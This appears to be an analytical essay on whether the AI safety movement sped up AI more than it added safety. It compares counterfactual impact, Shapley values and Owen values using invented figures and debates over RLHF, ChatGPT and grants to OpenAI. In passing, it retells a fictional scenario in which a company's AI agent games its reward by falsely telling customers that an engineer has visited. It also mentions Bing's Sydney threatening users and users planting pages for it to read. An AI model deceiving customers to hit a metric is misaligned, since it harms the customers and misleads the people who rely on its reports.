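If B had stayed out, M would have added four years of acceleration and three years' worth of safety gains, so its impact would have been −1 instead of +2. The movement does more good in the model when commercial developers are racing anyway, because most of the acceleration then happens without it. If p is the chance that B takes part whatever M does, M's expected impact is

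*2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1*

This is positive if p is more than a third. At an even chance it is +0.5.

The other methods give worse results at even odds. Without B, M's degree of responsibility is 1 for all four years of acceleration and for the safety gains, so its result is 3 − 4 = −1. Averaging this with the original 0 gives −0.5, a year-by-year version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. Without B, M's Shapley value is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, which averages with the original −1 to −1.75.

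The movement may also have affected whether B took part. Suppose the commercial developers entered only because M had persuaded them that advanced AI was possible and important. Removing M would then remove B as well, leaving only R and a net value of 0, so M's counterfactual impact would be −2 − 0 = −2. The figures in the table are the same as before, so the change from +2 to −2 comes entirely from a different assumption about how other people would have responded. A defender who says AI was coming anyway and a critic who says the movement started the race disagree about that assumption.

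### Which entries have evidence behind them

Even the model's bottom row, which is the best supported because it alone describes the actual world, is partly a guess, whereas in the salmon pond one can count the dead fish. The date of frontier AI is observable, but "five years early" compares it with the date in a world where none of the three took part, which has to be estimated. The safety gains have the same problem, and converting them into years of delay also requires a value judgement. People can at least see who took part, who paid and what research exists.

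The gap between that row and the one for B and R determines M's counterfactual impact, and people who were close to events have given opinions on it. *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a LessWrong discussion in which habryka and Ben Pace say that the movement's ideas and communities played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The remark is tentative, and insiders may overrate their own circle's influence, although this conclusion does not flatter it. The invented figure of one year looks low by comparison. If the movement had added three years instead, so that B alone would have brought AI forward by only two, M's counterfactual impact would be 3 − 3 = 0.

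*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines the world of B without M. AlexNet still happens, and Google, Microsoft and some Chinese laboratories carry on, but investment starts more slowly and the first model with a trillion parameters arrives years late. Companies catch up quickly once they notice that larger models work better, and by about 2027 the imagined world is nearly level with one popular forecast for the real one. In this story the movement brought early systems forward by years and the most powerful ones by much less, so a single figure for acceleration is too simple. The story also includes a little safety work without the movement, because misbehaving systems cost companies money. If that work were worth one of the three years, M's impact would fall from +2 to +1. However, this is only a story, and its author says that "none of this is evidence".

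The closest historical evidence for R without M comes from the period before 2000, when a few scientists gave warnings but no research field followed. That supports a figure near zero only for that period, because AI systems were weak then and receptive researchers would have had more reason to act once the systems improved.

Nobody has observed M without B. The closest approximation is perhaps DeepMind between 2010 and its sale to Google in 2014, when it ran partly on money that the movement had helped it find. But DeepMind was itself a commercial developer. The counterfactual calculation never uses this row, whereas the Shapley value depends on it heavily. If M alone would have brought AI forward by m years instead of four, M's share of the acceleration is ½ × m + ½ × 1, and its Shapley value is

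*1.5 − (m/2 + 0.5) = 1 − m/2*

This is −1 at m = 4, 0 at m = 2 and +1 at m = 0. Someone who thinks that a few writers and donors could not have hastened AI without companies to build it would set m at 0. The movement's degree-of-responsibility result would then rise to +2, equal to its counterfactual impact, and the results of all three methods would be favourable.

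## What would have happened without the movement

The invented case assumed that without the movement, commercial developers would have reached frontier AI one year later. People who know the laboratories have guessed at the real delay, from a few months to more than a decade. Most of these guesses were short blog comments with no model or data behind them, so the reasons given are more useful than the numbers.

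### Guesses at the speed-up

Several of these guesses come from the discussion under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), in which Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explained why they were closing a Berkeley workspace they had opened in August 2021 for people concerned with existential risk. Habryka runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum. He called the effect on AI timelines "quite large", and one reader who had heard him talk about the subject thought he might mean more than a decade.

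Habryka replied that a decade would be an extreme estimate of the expected speed-up. He didn't think AI was bound to arrive soon whatever anyone did, so individual decisions could matter a good deal. But he gave only about a 3% chance that the movement had brought AI forward by more than ten years. A 3% chance of a ten-year speed-up adds nearly four months to the average. Another commenter, who was angry about the history, put the expected speed-up at around five years.

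Someone who had helped revive LessWrong thought five years seemed low, having assumed people were talking about ten to forty. They did not find it obvious that five more years would be worth losing the forum's whole history, including its early statements of the alignment problem. Without the forum, they thought, people would have put perhaps a hundredth of the direct effort into the problem. On this view, one website's safety gains were worth roughly five years, compared with three for the entire movement in the invented case.

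The reader who had asked Habryka the question gave the most detailed argument for a low figure. They thought the movement may have moved the start of serious AGI work by as much as ten years, but the end by less than 48 months. The vision of general AI at companies such as DeepMind made it respectable to spend millions on training runs that would otherwise have looked silly. Without that vision, video game sales would still have funded better graphics cards. As the cards improved, more people could have afforded to try large models, until one of them got a striking result and convinced investors. The commenter had once done fringe AI work for fun and expected to have been among those people. A reader of Ngo's essay argued that other organisations were already scaling up by 2012, and also put the upper limit at 24 to 48 months.

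Another participant in the Lightcone discussion listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Sutskever, Hassabis and LeCun. The list suggests that the field would very likely have existed anyway, but it doesn't show who would have funded AGI research in 2010 or very large language models in 2019.

### Why a late starter might catch up

The low estimates depend on hardware getting cheaper while nobody is using it for large-scale AI. As an invented example, suppose that developers double their spending every year, that the price of computing halves every two years, and that 32,768 times their initial computing is enough to train AGI. They reach that level after ten years, when they spend 1,024 times as much and each dollar buys 32 times as much computing.

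Now suppose that everyone starts ten years later with the same initial budget. Computing is already 32 times cheaper, but if spending again doubles every year, AGI arrives six years and eight months late. In general, when spending doubles *g* times a year and hardware improves by *h* doublings a year,

*delay at the end = delay at the start × g/(g + h)*

In this example the delay is 10 × 1/(1 + ½), or about 6.7 years, so cheaper hardware alone closes a third of the ten-year gap. To arrive four years late instead, the developers would have to double their spending twice a year. They would then be spending 256 times their initial budget on hardware 128 times cheaper than in year zero, which again gives 32,768.

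So anyone who believes in a ten-year head start and a delay of under 48 months must also believe that investment would have grown much faster after a later start. That is plausible, because investors would have seen impressive results sooner after the first serious attempt. But the calculation includes only computing. If progress needs a series of ideas, each building on the one before, a late starter still has to work through them, and cheap chips help less.

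A commenter in a separate discussion of OpenAI used this contrast to estimate the company's own effect. If computing sets the pace, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, and OpenAI only gave the world an earlier look at the intermediate systems. If ideas set the pace, OpenAI brought AGI closer by finding them sooner. The commenter thought the second case was closer to the truth, and guessed that systems like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later without OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 and invest in training on human feedback. This estimate, which the commenter called eyeballing, covers one company's effect on chatbots, so it doesn't measure the movement's effect on the date of AGI.

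Another participant thought Google was only about six months from a release of its own. At one point Google probably had the most powerful language model in the world, PaLM, and did not sell it as a product. That is evidence that the technology would soon have existed without OpenAI, but also that a large company could choose not to release it.

DeepMind's history suggests that ideas and individuals mattered in the development of large language models. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that DeepMind's senior researchers expected AGI to come from agents learning in simulated worlds, and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. DeepMind began serious work on its own models only after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and argued for it. Irving started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020. DeepMind had money and computers,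 so it was not held back by a lack of cheap hardware. Yet Ngo rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she ignores how quickly computing gets cheaper.

Years lost at different times may also matter differently. One participant in the discussion of OpenAI argued that most alignment research done before language models existed would have been a dead end, because researchers had wrong ideas about what advanced AI would be like. On that view, the useful period for research runs from the first good language models to AGI, and OpenAI may have made both arrive earlier without shortening the time between them. The person who made the three-to-seven-year estimate accepted this framing and guessed that language models would always have appeared a fairly predictable time before AGI.

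### The overhang argument

The overhang argument for speeding AI up now to avoid a sudden jump later also assumes catch-up. Christiano, for example, argued that holding back work on human feedback would leave people underestimating AI for longer. He also argued that it was better for the first training runs of transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer spending $1 billion could quickly scale up much further.

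Ngo objects that people excused speeding up one input to AI progress after another, and he extends this objection beyond algorithms and investment. Some safety advocates worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others considered starting a large European AI project. Ngo calls the supposed limit on progress a "bottleneck of the gaps" because it is always whatever safety advocates have not yet helped to speed up.

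Chips were the best remaining candidate for a lasting limit. But five technology companies' capital spending now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production, and an investment fund run by people from the safety community has put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Many safety researchers also take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon improve their own software fast enough to need few extra chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he points out that the possibility undermines the case for having used up spare hardware.

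The defender who had told Ngo that the argument concerns the speed of the dangerous stage, not its date, added that self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips. The next commenter agreed in principle but thought the timing was about as bad as possible, because self-improvement might coincide with the steepest rise in hardware spending. A reader who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now thought that if the excitement over language models had come four years later, the four extra years of better chips would not have sped events up much.

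That concession affects the estimates of acceleration as well as the excuse for it. If later starters catch up only a little, the overhang argument was a poor reason to speed up, but the movement also brought AGI forward by closer to five years than one. People who say the movement barely changed the date of AGI are assuming the same rapid catch-up that made an overhang look dangerous.

In another discussion, Christiano thought the overhang effect had been real, and probably larger than the benefit of the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed around 2017. But he thought the other harms of acceleration were larger still, including that it left the safety community less time to grow. He attributed much of the overhang argument's popularity at OpenAI to motivated thinking.

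### A world without the warnings

The essay that imagines a quieter route to AGI combines the late start with the fast catch-up. In it, language models reach the public in 2025 as office software, which cloud companies sell without talk of general intelligence. Few developers pay to train the models on human preferences, so they are blunt and customers work around their faults. One telephone company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises and continues as before.

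Then businesses discover how much larger models can do. By that time a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train, compared with about a hundred million for the real one, and from 2027 companies spend billions on hardware. They hand over logistics, finance and much of their infrastructure to AI before many people think about safety, and no laboratory has a founder who has publicly worried about extinction.

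This story is not evidence, because its ending follows from its assumptions. In it, pressure from European regulators during the pandemic makes ASML, the Dutch company that controls the most advanced chip-making machines, license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and other chip companies, so chips are plentiful when demand surges. Without that fictional licensing, companies that discovered scaling late would have had to wait for hardware and might have caught up far more slowly.

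The author also assumes that Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned publicly about the technology, never become worried, so the story leaves out more than the early advocates. If capable chatbots would have alarmed Hinton anyway, some of the safety gains would have come without the movement, and the world would look less careless than it does in the story.

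### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has had more scrutiny than any other link in the causal chain. In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler alternative, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, and ChatGPT used it.

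In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had wanted a basic method in place so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods. He thought RLHF made little difference to what companies earned, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF as it became more useful. In a footnote, he guessed that his work had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

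In the comments, Habryka said he was very confused by this. RLHF seemed to him the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He compared ChatGPT's effect to that of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, mostly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

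Christiano replied that the public had underestimated language models and would have been surprised sooner or later, probably by GPT-4. He also thought Habryka's reasoning would credit too many causes with too much, because if OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's money, Google's hesitation and the release of ChatGPT each had such a large effect, the total would far exceed the variation in AI investment to be explained.

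He then partly withdrew this objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their effects need not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The $3 million of impact behind Victoria's $1 million donation arose differently, because three parties were each necessary, but in both cases correctly estimated individual effects can add up to more than the total.

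Christiano's and Habryka's estimates moved closer once they agreed that AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made an extra $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks. His estimate was higher because he thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race. Both suspected that drawing more companies and people into the field mattered more than the number of weeks.

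They still disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning would have produced much the same ChatGPT. Christiano cited two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with supervised methods and the other with RLHF, and said he had seen real but modest differences between them. Other readers noted that the two models might have differed in more than their training method. One thought that most of the excitement about ChatGPT came from its free and convenient chat window.

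Habryka thought Microsoft had provided a better test. In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, known to users as Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and it insulted and threatened people. An outside researcher guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, this alternative to RLHF had produced a chatbot that no company could sell for long. His argument depends on that guess, and Sydney could also search the web, which let mischievous users plant pages for it to find.

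Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that its testers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. Ngo read the paper as saying that the larger model had already received supervised fine-tuning. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organisation METR, said the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its testers. Ngo accepted that this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure, but he still found it suspicious that Christiano, who had worked on such research, left the result out of his defence.

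The comparison makes it hard to believe that RLHF was a minor refinement, at least for making answers pleasant to read, but it doesn't show how long another company would have taken to develop it. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unimpressed because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and might have refused if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Schulman's example is therefore much better evidence of what would have happened without Christiano than of what would have happened without the movement.

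### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, later said in an interview that part of the purpose was to get a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years and influence its early decisions. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but called the idea that OpenAI had been a force for harm "highly debatable", because he thought whatever company would have existed in its place would have cared less about the risks.

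In an online discussion of the grant, one supporter imagined that it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called this an amazingly good trade. It would be, since 0.001% of ten years is less than an hour, but the supporter admitted that the true speed-up was probably far larger. A critic thought that a speed-up of 0.1%, or under four days in ten years, might outweigh the same 5% gain in focus, but said that a decent argument could change their mind.

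The supporter then argued that the money hardly mattered compared with the people. A grant from a respected foundation also looked like an endorsement, and many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI. The supporter estimated that people with such motives had together brought AGI forward by six months to three years, but noted that the grant hadn't brought most of them there. The figure therefore doesn't measure the grant's impact and is closer to an estimate for one part of the movement.

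The effect of this influence is equally uncertain. When OpenAI promised 20% of its computing to alignment research over four years, a participant said that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing OpenAI had in 2023, while the computing used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. OpenAI later disbanded the alignment team it had set up with that promise.

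### What each method takes from the estimates

The estimates look wildly inconsistent until one notices that each removes something different from history.

| What is missing | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | Powerful AI | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks (Christiano), 8–16 weeks (Habryka) |
| OpenAI staff with effective altruist or similar motives | AGI | 6 months to 3 years |
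| OpenAI's decisions to scale up and use RLHF | Systems like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
| The movement | AGI | Under 4 years, or about 5 |

The delays generally grow as more people are removed from the scenario, as they would if contributors could replace one another. Christiano's colleagues might have done his work within days or weeks of him, but if the whole movement were missing, nobody inside it would be left to do the work. Each person's counterfactual impact can therefore be small even when the group's is large, as it was for the ten people who copied GPT-2.

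Calculating the movement's counterfactual impact requires only the last row and a value for the safety gains. The Shapley value also requires an estimate of what the movement would have achieved without commercial developers, and none of these discussions includes one. Assigning degrees of responsibility requires judging who would have been sufficient, for instance whether Google would have produced a product like ChatGPT by itself before a given date.

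The invented case shows how much the range matters. Frontier AI still arrives five years early, the movement alone would still have brought it forward by four years, and the safety gains are still worth three. Only the acceleration that the movement adds to the commercial developers' work changes. The more it adds, the less the developers would have achieved alone.

| Acceleration the movement adds | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility, year by year |
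|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | +2.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| 4 years | −1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 years | −2 | −3 | −2 |

The counterfactual figures are 3 − 0.5, 3 − 4 and 3 − 5. Under the Shapley value, the movement's share of the acceleration is half of the four years it would have caused alone plus half of what it adds to the developers' acceleration, so each extra year it adds lowers its net score by only half a point. Under degrees of responsibility, the movement's share in the top row is half of the four years that either side could have produced, none of the next six months, which the developers could have produced alone, and all of the last six months, which needed both. That makes 2.5 years of acceleration against safety gains of 3.

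Serious guesses at how much the movement sped up AI include both half a year and five years, so the evidence doesn't settle whether its counterfactual impact was positive or negative. The Shapley value is negative in every row, but only because of the assumption that the movement would have caused four years of acceleration by itself, the figure with the least evidence behind it. The value placed on safety matters just as much. If the safety gains were worth five years, as the person who would not readily trade away LessWrong implied, a five-year speed-up would give a counterfactual impact of zero.

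## Who counts as the movement and what counts as its effect

Imagining history without the movement requires deciding whom to remove. Removing only Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their donors gives a very different history from removing Musk, Altman and the Amodeis as well, which by definition also removes OpenAI and Anthropic. Calculating Shapley values or degrees of responsibility also requires a list of actors, and judging conduct requires knowing whose conduct it is. Every method needs a list of effects too. People who agree about what happened at the laboratories still disagree about which actors and effects to include.

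### Founders who feared AI

If the movement includes everyone who warned of catastrophe before about 2016, plus those they recruited or funded, it is larger than critics or defenders usually have in mind. It includes Musk because of his 2015 warnings, so founding OpenAI counts as something the movement did. Excluding him on the grounds that he mainly wanted to beat Google would require judging his motives, and his emails contain evidence both for and against that.

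Schneier and Sanders (2026), who write from outside the movement, argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders of both companies feared firms like Google and Meta would steer AI towards harmful, even catastrophic, results, and that the same market incentives then co-opted the new laboratories. If so, whether OpenAI counts as part of the movement depends on the date. Its founders in 2015 may belong with the advocates, while the company that competed for ChatGPT customers seven years later looks like a separate actor.

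It is also hard to say when the movement began. A reader of *What just happened?* pointed out that when Thiel met Hassabis in 2010, Yudkowsky had given up his early wish to hasten superintelligence, but his institute as a whole had not. If so, the Summit was partly a conference for enthusiasts, and its help to DeepMind resulted from an optimism that the movement later abandoned. Some effective altruists likewise deny responsibility for DeepMind because it is older than effective altruism. Others answer that effective altruists claim credit for GiveWell, which is also older.

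Another reader of the same essay doubted that "the alignment community" can be culpable at all. Different parts of the community had different plans, although Ngo's complaint assumes there was only one, and a verdict on the whole movement can hide a good record in one part and a bad one in another. One commenter thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work had not made matters much worse, but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had. Another described effective altruists as people who disagreed with the institute on important points and had more money and ambition.

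### Anthropic on both lists

Anthropic could be counted as an effect of the movement, a member of it or an independent actor. If it is an effect, it would not exist without the movement, and its research and its competition with other laboratories both count toward the movement's impact. If it is a member, its decisions are the movement's decisions. If it is independent, an analyst has to estimate what it would have done without the movement, a question that is close to meaningless because its founders left OpenAI over safety and Tallinn led its first funding round. Tallinn may be right that venture capitalists would have replaced his money, but the company they funded would still have needed founders with the same reasons for leaving OpenAI.

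Counting Anthropic as both an effect of the movement and a partner in it can count the same contribution twice. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's safety research is worth one year. An assessor who credits the movement with the whole year for having produced Anthropic, and then credits Anthropic with half of it as a partner, has assigned a year and a half of credit. It seems cleanest to divide Anthropic's history at its founding, treating the founding as partly an effect of the movement and the later choices as the company's own, though the movement can still share responsibility for them.

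People who agree on whether Anthropic is part of the movement or one of its effects may still disagree about whether it is a gain. A reader told Ngo that many of the people he hoped to persuade think it is good that Anthropic exists, because it has done more alignment research than whatever company would have taken its place, and because it would probably support a pause. Ngo distrusted the second kind of benefit. He thought that people who believe the world is better whenever they hold more power can keep postponing the time when their influence has to produce something. He would feel significantly better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. His argument is a good reason to count influence as a safety gain only when somebody has used it.

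### The capacity-building exchange

Funders call recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks "capacity-building". *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) defends it. The piece was written by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) whose team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A commenter replied that, loosely speaking, capacity-building had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter said it was not clear that these should be counted, but that if they are, the work "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

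Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He answered that anyone who counts costs so broadly must count benefits just as broadly. He said the movement's long public record of worrying about the problem for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI, might be worth more than the acceleration. Another participant agreed, and added that without the movement the world would face the same risks more blindly and with little extra time.

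The rule is sound, because a critic who traces harms through Legg's reading, Thiel's investment and Musk's jealousy can't count only the safety papers that the movement paid for. But following it doesn't make the gains and harms balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow count gives safety gains worth one year and half a year of acceleration. Broadening both lists might raise these to three years and five, a net loss of two years, or to six and five, a net gain of one. Both broad counts follow the rule. The participant who agreed with Habryka needed a separate counterfactual claim to reach a favourable verdict, namely that the acceleration had been too small to take away much useful time.

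It is also hard to count harms and gains equally broadly, because they leave different kinds of evidence. The founding of a laboratory leaves company papers and, for OpenAI, court exhibits. An official who takes a warning seriously because of a book she read ten years ago leaves almost no record. An assessor who demands documents for everything will exclude more of the gains, but one who demands none lets defenders credit the movement with every worried official. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, separated direct funding, including a $500 million investment in Anthropic by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, from indirect support such as job recommendations and a 2015 conference that Musk attended. Remmelt suggested starting with the grants because the rest easily gets vague. That works if the grants are compared with grants for safety research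 rather than with a change in public opinion.

FTX also shows why two lists may not be enough. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, went to prison for defrauding customers. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker counted his actions among the movement's substantial negatives, though they fit under neither acceleration nor lost safety.

The gains, like the harms, have many contributors. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that is itself part of this effort, attributes some of the safety field's growth to the rise of language models. 80,000 Hours thinks the field would have grown much less without active recruitment, and cites a Coefficient Giving survey as evidence. The grantmaker's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 listed a programme its team was funding among the four main influences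 on their careers. Yudkowsky's writing appeared on 11% of the 329 lists, and Bostrom's on 4%.

Coefficient Giving admits that finding some respondents through organisations that do capacity-building weakens its survey. It also chose people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the sample can show what brought them in but not how many others the same programmes sent into ordinary AI development. Habryka's rule, applied strictly, also has the uncomfortable result that if the movement hastened the language models that alarmed people into joining the field, it gets some credit for those recruits.

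When a commenter worried that recruits would go into capabilities, the reply used the example of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. With made-up numbers, if 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. One participant put MATS's real figure at three alumni in capabilities for every hundred in safety, while someone from MATS put it at one for every eight, about four times as high. Both figures depend on what counts as safety work. Another commenter objected that research which keeps today's systems well behaved may speed up capabilities without helping to control much more powerful systems, so some people counted under safety belong at least partly under capabilities. Progress in capabilities can also speed up while the ratio improves, since the 500 extra capabilities researchers still do their work.

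Habryka thought the bigger problem was treating capacity-building as one thing. He expected some of it to be predictably very good and some very bad, with the bad undermining what the good had achieved. His rough test was whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. If he is right, a single figure for the whole movement's impact averages the benefits of some programmes with the harms of others.

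### One developer or nine

The list of actors can change the answer even when nobody disputes the history. In the invented case, where the movement M and the commercial developers B could each bring frontier AI forward by four years alone or five together, M's Shapley result was 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. That calculation treated all the developers as one actor only for convenience.

Now replace B with n firms, any one of which could supply the four years by itself. Extra firms add nothing. M adds four years if it joins before every firm, which happens in 1 out of every n + 1 orders, and one year otherwise. Its share of the acceleration is

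*4 × 1/(n + 1) + 1 × n/(n + 1) = (4 + n)/(n + 1)*

| Number of firms | M's Shapley share of acceleration | Shapley result | Degree-of-responsibility result | Counterfactual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | +1.33 | +2 |
| 9 | 1.3 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +2 |

M's record changes from bad to good as the assessor lists more firms. AI still arrives five years early, and would have arrived four years early without M. But each added firm might also have come first, so it takes some of the responsibility for the four years of acceleration that would have happened without M.

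A critic can also change the result by splitting the developers differently. If the four years need all n firms together (a chip maker, a cloud company and so on), M adds four years unless it joins last, when it adds one, and its share becomes (4n + 1)/(n + 1). With five firms that is 3.5, and the result falls to −2. The result therefore depends on the assumption about whether the firms could replace one another. The safety side changes too if R is split into the receptive researchers, companies and officials it stood for. If the gains needed all three groups as well as M, M's share would be a quarter of three years, or 0.75, instead of 1.5.

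*Shapley values* gives an example of this effect from charity. When the Indian government counts as one actor, the charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at 40 cents each. When the same government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each. Sempere found it interesting that the charity still looked cheaper than the agencies, whose cost was about $17 per vaccination. The ranking held in his example, which is a fair point in the method's favour, though the charity's cost per vaccination rose more than fivefold.

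Any formula that keeps two of the Shapley value's main attractions will sometimes give different shares depending on how people draw up the list of actors. Those attractions are that the shares add up to the total and that actors who never make a difference get nothing. In *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, van den Brink (2012) proved that no method with both properties can also have *collusion neutrality*, which means that when two actors merge and act as one, their combined share stays the same.

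The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition equal weight, is neutral in this sense, but its shares need not add up to the whole outcome. With two firms in the invented case, the firms together get 2.5 years of acceleration, as the single developer did. M gets 1.75, so the shares total 4.25 years instead of 5. M's share still changes because neutrality applies only to the actors who merge.

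van den Brink also found an exception, for actors linked in a network without loops where only connected groups can cooperate. The early AI world doesn't fit it. Thiel invested in Hassabis's company, Hassabis recruited Musk to his oversight committee, Musk founded OpenAI with Altman, and Altman talked to Thiel about DeepMind, which closes the loop.

### Dividing among groups first

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for actors who belong to groups. As *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) explains, it works in two steps, first dividing the total among the groups and then dividing each group's share among its members. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) sets out the formal version, in which an actor joins some members of its own group after certain other groups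 have already arrived in full:

*Owen value of i = the sum, over every set R of other groups and every set S of other members of i's group, of [r!(m − r − 1)!/m!] × [s!(b − s − 1)!/b!] × [v(R, S and i) − v(R and S)]*

Here m is the number of groups, b is the number of members in i's group, r is the number of groups in R, and s is the number of members in S. Averaging i's marginal contribution over only the joining orders that keep each group's members next to each other gives the same value.

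With M and five firms there are 720 orders, and M comes first in 120 of them. If the firms must arrive together, only 240 orders remain, and M still comes first in 120. M therefore adds four years in half the orders and one year in the other half, so its share returns to 2.5 and its result to −1. The five firms divide the other 2.5 years equally and get 0.5 each, compared with 0.7 each without the grouping. Grouping the firms therefore improves their result and worsens the movement's.

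*New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* gives the general reason, which is that the members of a group together receive exactly what the group would receive as one actor. This is called the *quotient game property*. An assessor can therefore split the firms within their group as finely as she likes without changing M. If every group has one member, the Owen value is the ordinary Shapley value.

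But people will now argue about the groups. "A priori" in the title means that someone chooses the groups before the calculation starts, so the calculation can't show which ones are right. Suppose one of the five firms resembles Anthropic, and the assessor groups it with M and puts the other four in a second group. M and that firm together get 3 of the 5 years of acceleration, 1.75 for M and 1.25 for the firm, so M's result is 1.5 − 1.75 = −0.25.

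The firms could be grouped as one actor because they respond to the same customers and investors. But they also compete, and OpenAI's founders set it up partly to stop DeepMind. The movement is no more united than the firms are, since an early objection to OpenAI came from within the movement's own circle. An assessor who treats rival companies as separate actors but quarrelling donors and writers as one should explain why.

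If M is also split into five organisations, each able to do everything M did, their combined share of the acceleration is again 2.5 years, because they now equal the firms in number. But they are also interchangeable as partners to R, like the seven applicants for one job, so their combined share of the safety gains drops from 1.5 to 0.5, and the movement's result is −2.

### Removing one organisation or all of them

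Counterfactual impact has an advantage here. M's impact is +2 however many firms there are, because removing M leaves them all in place. But the firms' own impacts depend on their number. A single developer had an impact of −1, whereas each of five interchangeable firms has an impact of zero, so an industry could avoid blame under this measure by splitting into interchangeable firms.

If any one of the movement's five organisations would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. If all five were necessary, each can claim the full +2, and their claims add up to +10. Sempere mentions the Iodine Global Network as a real example of the first case, since it would have no counterfactual impact if another organisation would otherwise have done its work.

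The result also depends on who counts as part of the movement. Removing M alone gives +2 in the invented case, but an assessor who counts the commercial firms as members must remove them too, which gives −2. The commenter who thought capacity-building was strongly negative if the laboratories are counted had noticed this. Counting the laboratories as effects of the movement gives the same result as counting them as members, because removing the movement removes them in both cases.

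Splitting the firms into separate variables changes degrees of responsibility even more than it changes Shapley values. The first four years of acceleration depend on M only if all n firms are absent, so M's degree of responsibility for each of those years is 1/(n + 1). Its degree is still 1 for the fifth year and for the three years' worth of safety gains. With nine firms, acceleration totals 4/10 + 1 = 1.4, against safety gains of 3. If the assessor treats the firms as a single variable, one change removes them all and M's net result returns to 0.

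### Choices to make beforehand

Assessment can still be useful, but it is safer to list the movement's members and effects before seeing the totals. An assessor who draws up the lists afterwards can get a positive or negative net effect almost at will. The list of members needs a cut-off date and a membership test that also applies to people the assessor would rather exclude. For example, if giving money before 2016 makes someone a member, then Peter Thiel is a member.

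At any given time, each organisation should count as either part of the movement or one of its effects, not both. Assessors should apply the same causal test to harms and gains, requiring the same standard of evidence and allowing the same number of steps from the advocates' own acts. An assessor who traces a chain from an introduction in 2010 to the release of ChatGPT should also trace equally long chains from the early essays to the people who now write AI policy, and should not give either chain more weight for being well documented.

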